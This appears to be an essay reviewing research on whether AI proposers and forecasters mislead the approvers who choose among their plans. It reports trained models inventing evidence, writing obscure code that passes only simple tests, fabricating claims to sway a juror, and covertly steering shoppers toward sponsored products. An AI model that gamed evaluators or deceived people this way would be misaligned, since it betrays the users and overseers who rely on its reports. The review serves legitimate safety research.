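Oesterheld's worry about deception seems to apply more to proposers than to zero-sum forecasters. A proposer that earns more when its plan is chosen gains by making that plan look good, while two zero-sum forecasters who know the same things do not. But the approver's mistakes can matter even if every forecast is honest. Suppose the approver must choose between plan A, worth 60, and plan B, worth 80, and after reading the forecasts it misjudges each plan's value by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10.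 It will pick plan A about 8% of the time. If there are nine plans worth 60, it will pick one of them about 33% of the time. A's proposer could improve its chances just by submitting nine versions of its plan.

Random mistakes in valuing a result do less harm because they make a share noisier without changing the proposer's average pay for any plan. Oesterheld has the better argument on this point, as long as the mistakes are random and proposers can't influence them.

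### How a model could come to steer decisions

Each of Hudson's four routes (a search over forecasts, selection between models, training on past questions and new ways of building models) could produce a forecaster that steers decisions, even if its developers did not intend it to.

If developers apply reinforcement learning to live decisions, steering can arise without any of these routes. Training strengthens whatever forecasts preceded high rewards after the approver reacted to them, whether those forecasts were accurate or merely led to a plan that was easier to predict.

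Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared two versions of a model. One believed that the grader rewarded completing the task while the company's leadership demanded honesty, and the other believed the reverse. Early in reinforcement learning, the two versions behaved much alike. Later in training, whether the model lied depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded, both when it could break an explicit promise and when it could falsify regulatory reports. The experiment didn't involve forecasting, but a model like this could plausibly treat a live decision as another chance to earn a score.

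Telling a model about an incentive has a different effect from training on it. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a number between 0 and 1 to report to a receiver. The receiver wanted to act on the true number, but the model's payoff was highest if the receiver acted on a number larger by a known bias of up to 0.12. In theory, such an adviser can credibly report at most a range, and at a bias of 0.12 it can reveal only which of two ranges contains the number. The models instead tended to state the true number plus the bias. An approver that knows the bias can subtract it, but one that accepts the report as true is misled by the full bias.

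Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. The reasoning models could often name a correct range when told how many ranges the theory allowed, so they had at least some of the ability to be strategic but mostly didn't use it. Training them for reward might lead them to use it more.

### Models trained to win approval

The best-known experiment on this predates current models. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or training on human ratings, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then had 3 minutes to judge each answer or 10 minutes to judge each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

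For the questions, the researchers tried two rewards, one that imitated people's ratings of arguments and one that imitated general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because the evaluators mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
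|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. On the questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments. The programs became harder to read, which forced evaluators to rely on tests. One wrong program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem was also wrong, but it passed 58.3%, and its clear structure made the error easy to find.

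Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were actually correct. The models then answered correctly more often, and their wrong answers fooled people far less often. On the questions, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators said they were unsure. This is the drawback of a selection gain of zero, because the training did not reward the model for explaining a good answer well.

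The correctness reward paid for a right answer even if the evaluator rejected it, so this result doesn't carry over to a winner-only share.

More recent work rewards persuasion directly. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had models act as prosecutors in historical London trials. The reward was the rise in an AI juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. When the juror's probability started at 0.1, the smaller model raised it by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after 100 training steps. Invented claims per trial increased from about one to more than six.

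Models trained against a skeptical juror used false information in nearly all trials, compared with 73% for those trained against a neutral juror. An approver that is harder to convince may therefore receive more fabricated claims, unless it checks them.

The training also made the models worse at recognizing their own fabrications, even outside the trial. This would be a serious problem for a proposer, which might lose the ability to forecast its own plan honestly. Wei and colleagues reduced the damage most by combining guidance on acceptable arguments with penalties for misleading ones. Training the models to detect fabrications did not reliably help by itself.

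Competition for an audience has a similar effect. In the simulations in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), training that raised sales by 6.3% also raised deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation.

### Feedback after the consequences

The closest experiment to replacing a reward for approval with a share of realized outcomes concerns shopping advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to help customers choose among three products whose features only the chatbot could see. Under ordinary RLHF, a simulated customer rated the advice right after the conversation and purchasing decision, while under their method the customer first learned whether the product met the customer's requirements.

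Training on immediate ratings taught the chatbot to create false optimism. It told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two of the three products had one, when none did. As training continued, customers' satisfaction rose while the value of their purchases fell below zero, the value of buying nothing. Training on feedback given after the consequences raised both satisfaction and value.

Liang and colleagues then tested the trained models on 200 people. On the value measure, a product scores −1 if it doesn't meet the requirement and at most 1 if it does.

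| Average result | Immediate feedback | Feedback after consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

During training, another model simulated the consequences. Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate, because the chatbot's claims to the customer don't affect the simulated outcome. For example, a chatbot might persuade a customer to expect an 8K screen, but that wouldn't make the simulated product have one.

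This supports Oesterheld's view that people judge results better than predictions, at least when results are easy to check. A screen either has 8K resolution or doesn't, and the chatbot had no chance to argue about the result afterward. The results of many business and policy plans are much more open to interpretation.

An adviser can also learn from results without anyone rating its advice. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) trains a critic to comment on an agent's work during a task. The critic's reward is the agent's final result, much like a common share. A small critic trained alongside one agent also improved three other agents. This shows that the reward can produce useful advice, but not how the critic would behave if it could influence how success is measured.

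### How persuasive current models are

This matters more if models are good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policy issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They shifted people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 percentage points relative to a neutral conversation, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

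The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can supply. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and the AI systems about 294. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did only as well as debaters who had received extra coaching. An approver could therefore weaken a proposer's influence by limiting the length of its arguments, although the proposer would still be as persuasive as an elite debater. The participants also heard only one side, so an approver that reads rival plans and critiques should be harder to sway.

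*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that donation decisions were about the same whether people got advice from an AI, a person or no one. This may differ from the canvassing experiment because the model was giving advice instead of raising money. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversation it adapted its recommendations to the user's own view. Asking a proposer directly what it would recommend may likewise reveal little about what it will say to an approver.

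People often fail to notice when a model is promoting a product. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalog in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored. Of those using a search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. Fewer than a quarter of the chatbot's users reported noticing any bias. Labeling the sponsored books and warning people in advance lowered the share who chose one from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Telling an approver how its proposers earn their reward may therefore not protect it much.

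Salvi and colleagues also offered participants \$1 instead of their book. People whom the chatbot had steered kept the book about as often as everyone else. When they learned about the sponsorship, the proportion who kept it fell by only about 5 percentage points. This is a concern for share payments that depend on the approver's satisfaction, because a proposer that has persuaded someone to approve a plan may also have raised that person's opinion of it. The evidence is indirect, since the participants hadn't yet read the books.

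### How well models forecast

Accuracy scores are now an established training reward in research on forecasting models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review of this work, describes a 14-billion-parameter model that matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. Developers can label questions about past events automatically, so they don't need people to rate the answers. The review warns that rewarding a model for a single realized outcome can teach it to rationalize whatever happened. *AlphaBet* adds a small safeguard for agents that keep a notebook between forecasts, by checking that the notebook agrees with the forecast they submit.

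The best AI forecasters now perform about as well as the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. The gap was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in summer 2026.

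Other comparisons gave similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI models probably now forecast as well as superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records). It last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus tournament, which was still running that August. He works with a company that builds one of the bots.

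These results suggest that a model could give an approver valuable forecasts if it had a reason to be honest. They don't show that it would be honest about its own plan, because a tournament forecast doesn't influence which questions get scored.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have trained proposers under both schemes and compared how often they mislead an approver. Wen and colleagues compared approval with correctness, and Liang and colleagues compared ratings before and after the consequences, but neither study scored forecasts for accuracy. Hudson's simulation compared plain accuracy scoring with zero-sum scoring, but it had no share payment and no written arguments.

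A direct test would give the same models plans of known quality and reward them with either a share of the outcome or an accuracy score. An approver that couldn't see the plans' quality would choose one and observe only its result. Researchers would need to measure both the number of false claims and the value the approver lost because of them. Some trials should also let the proposers argue about how well the chosen plan turned out, which none of these experiments allowed.
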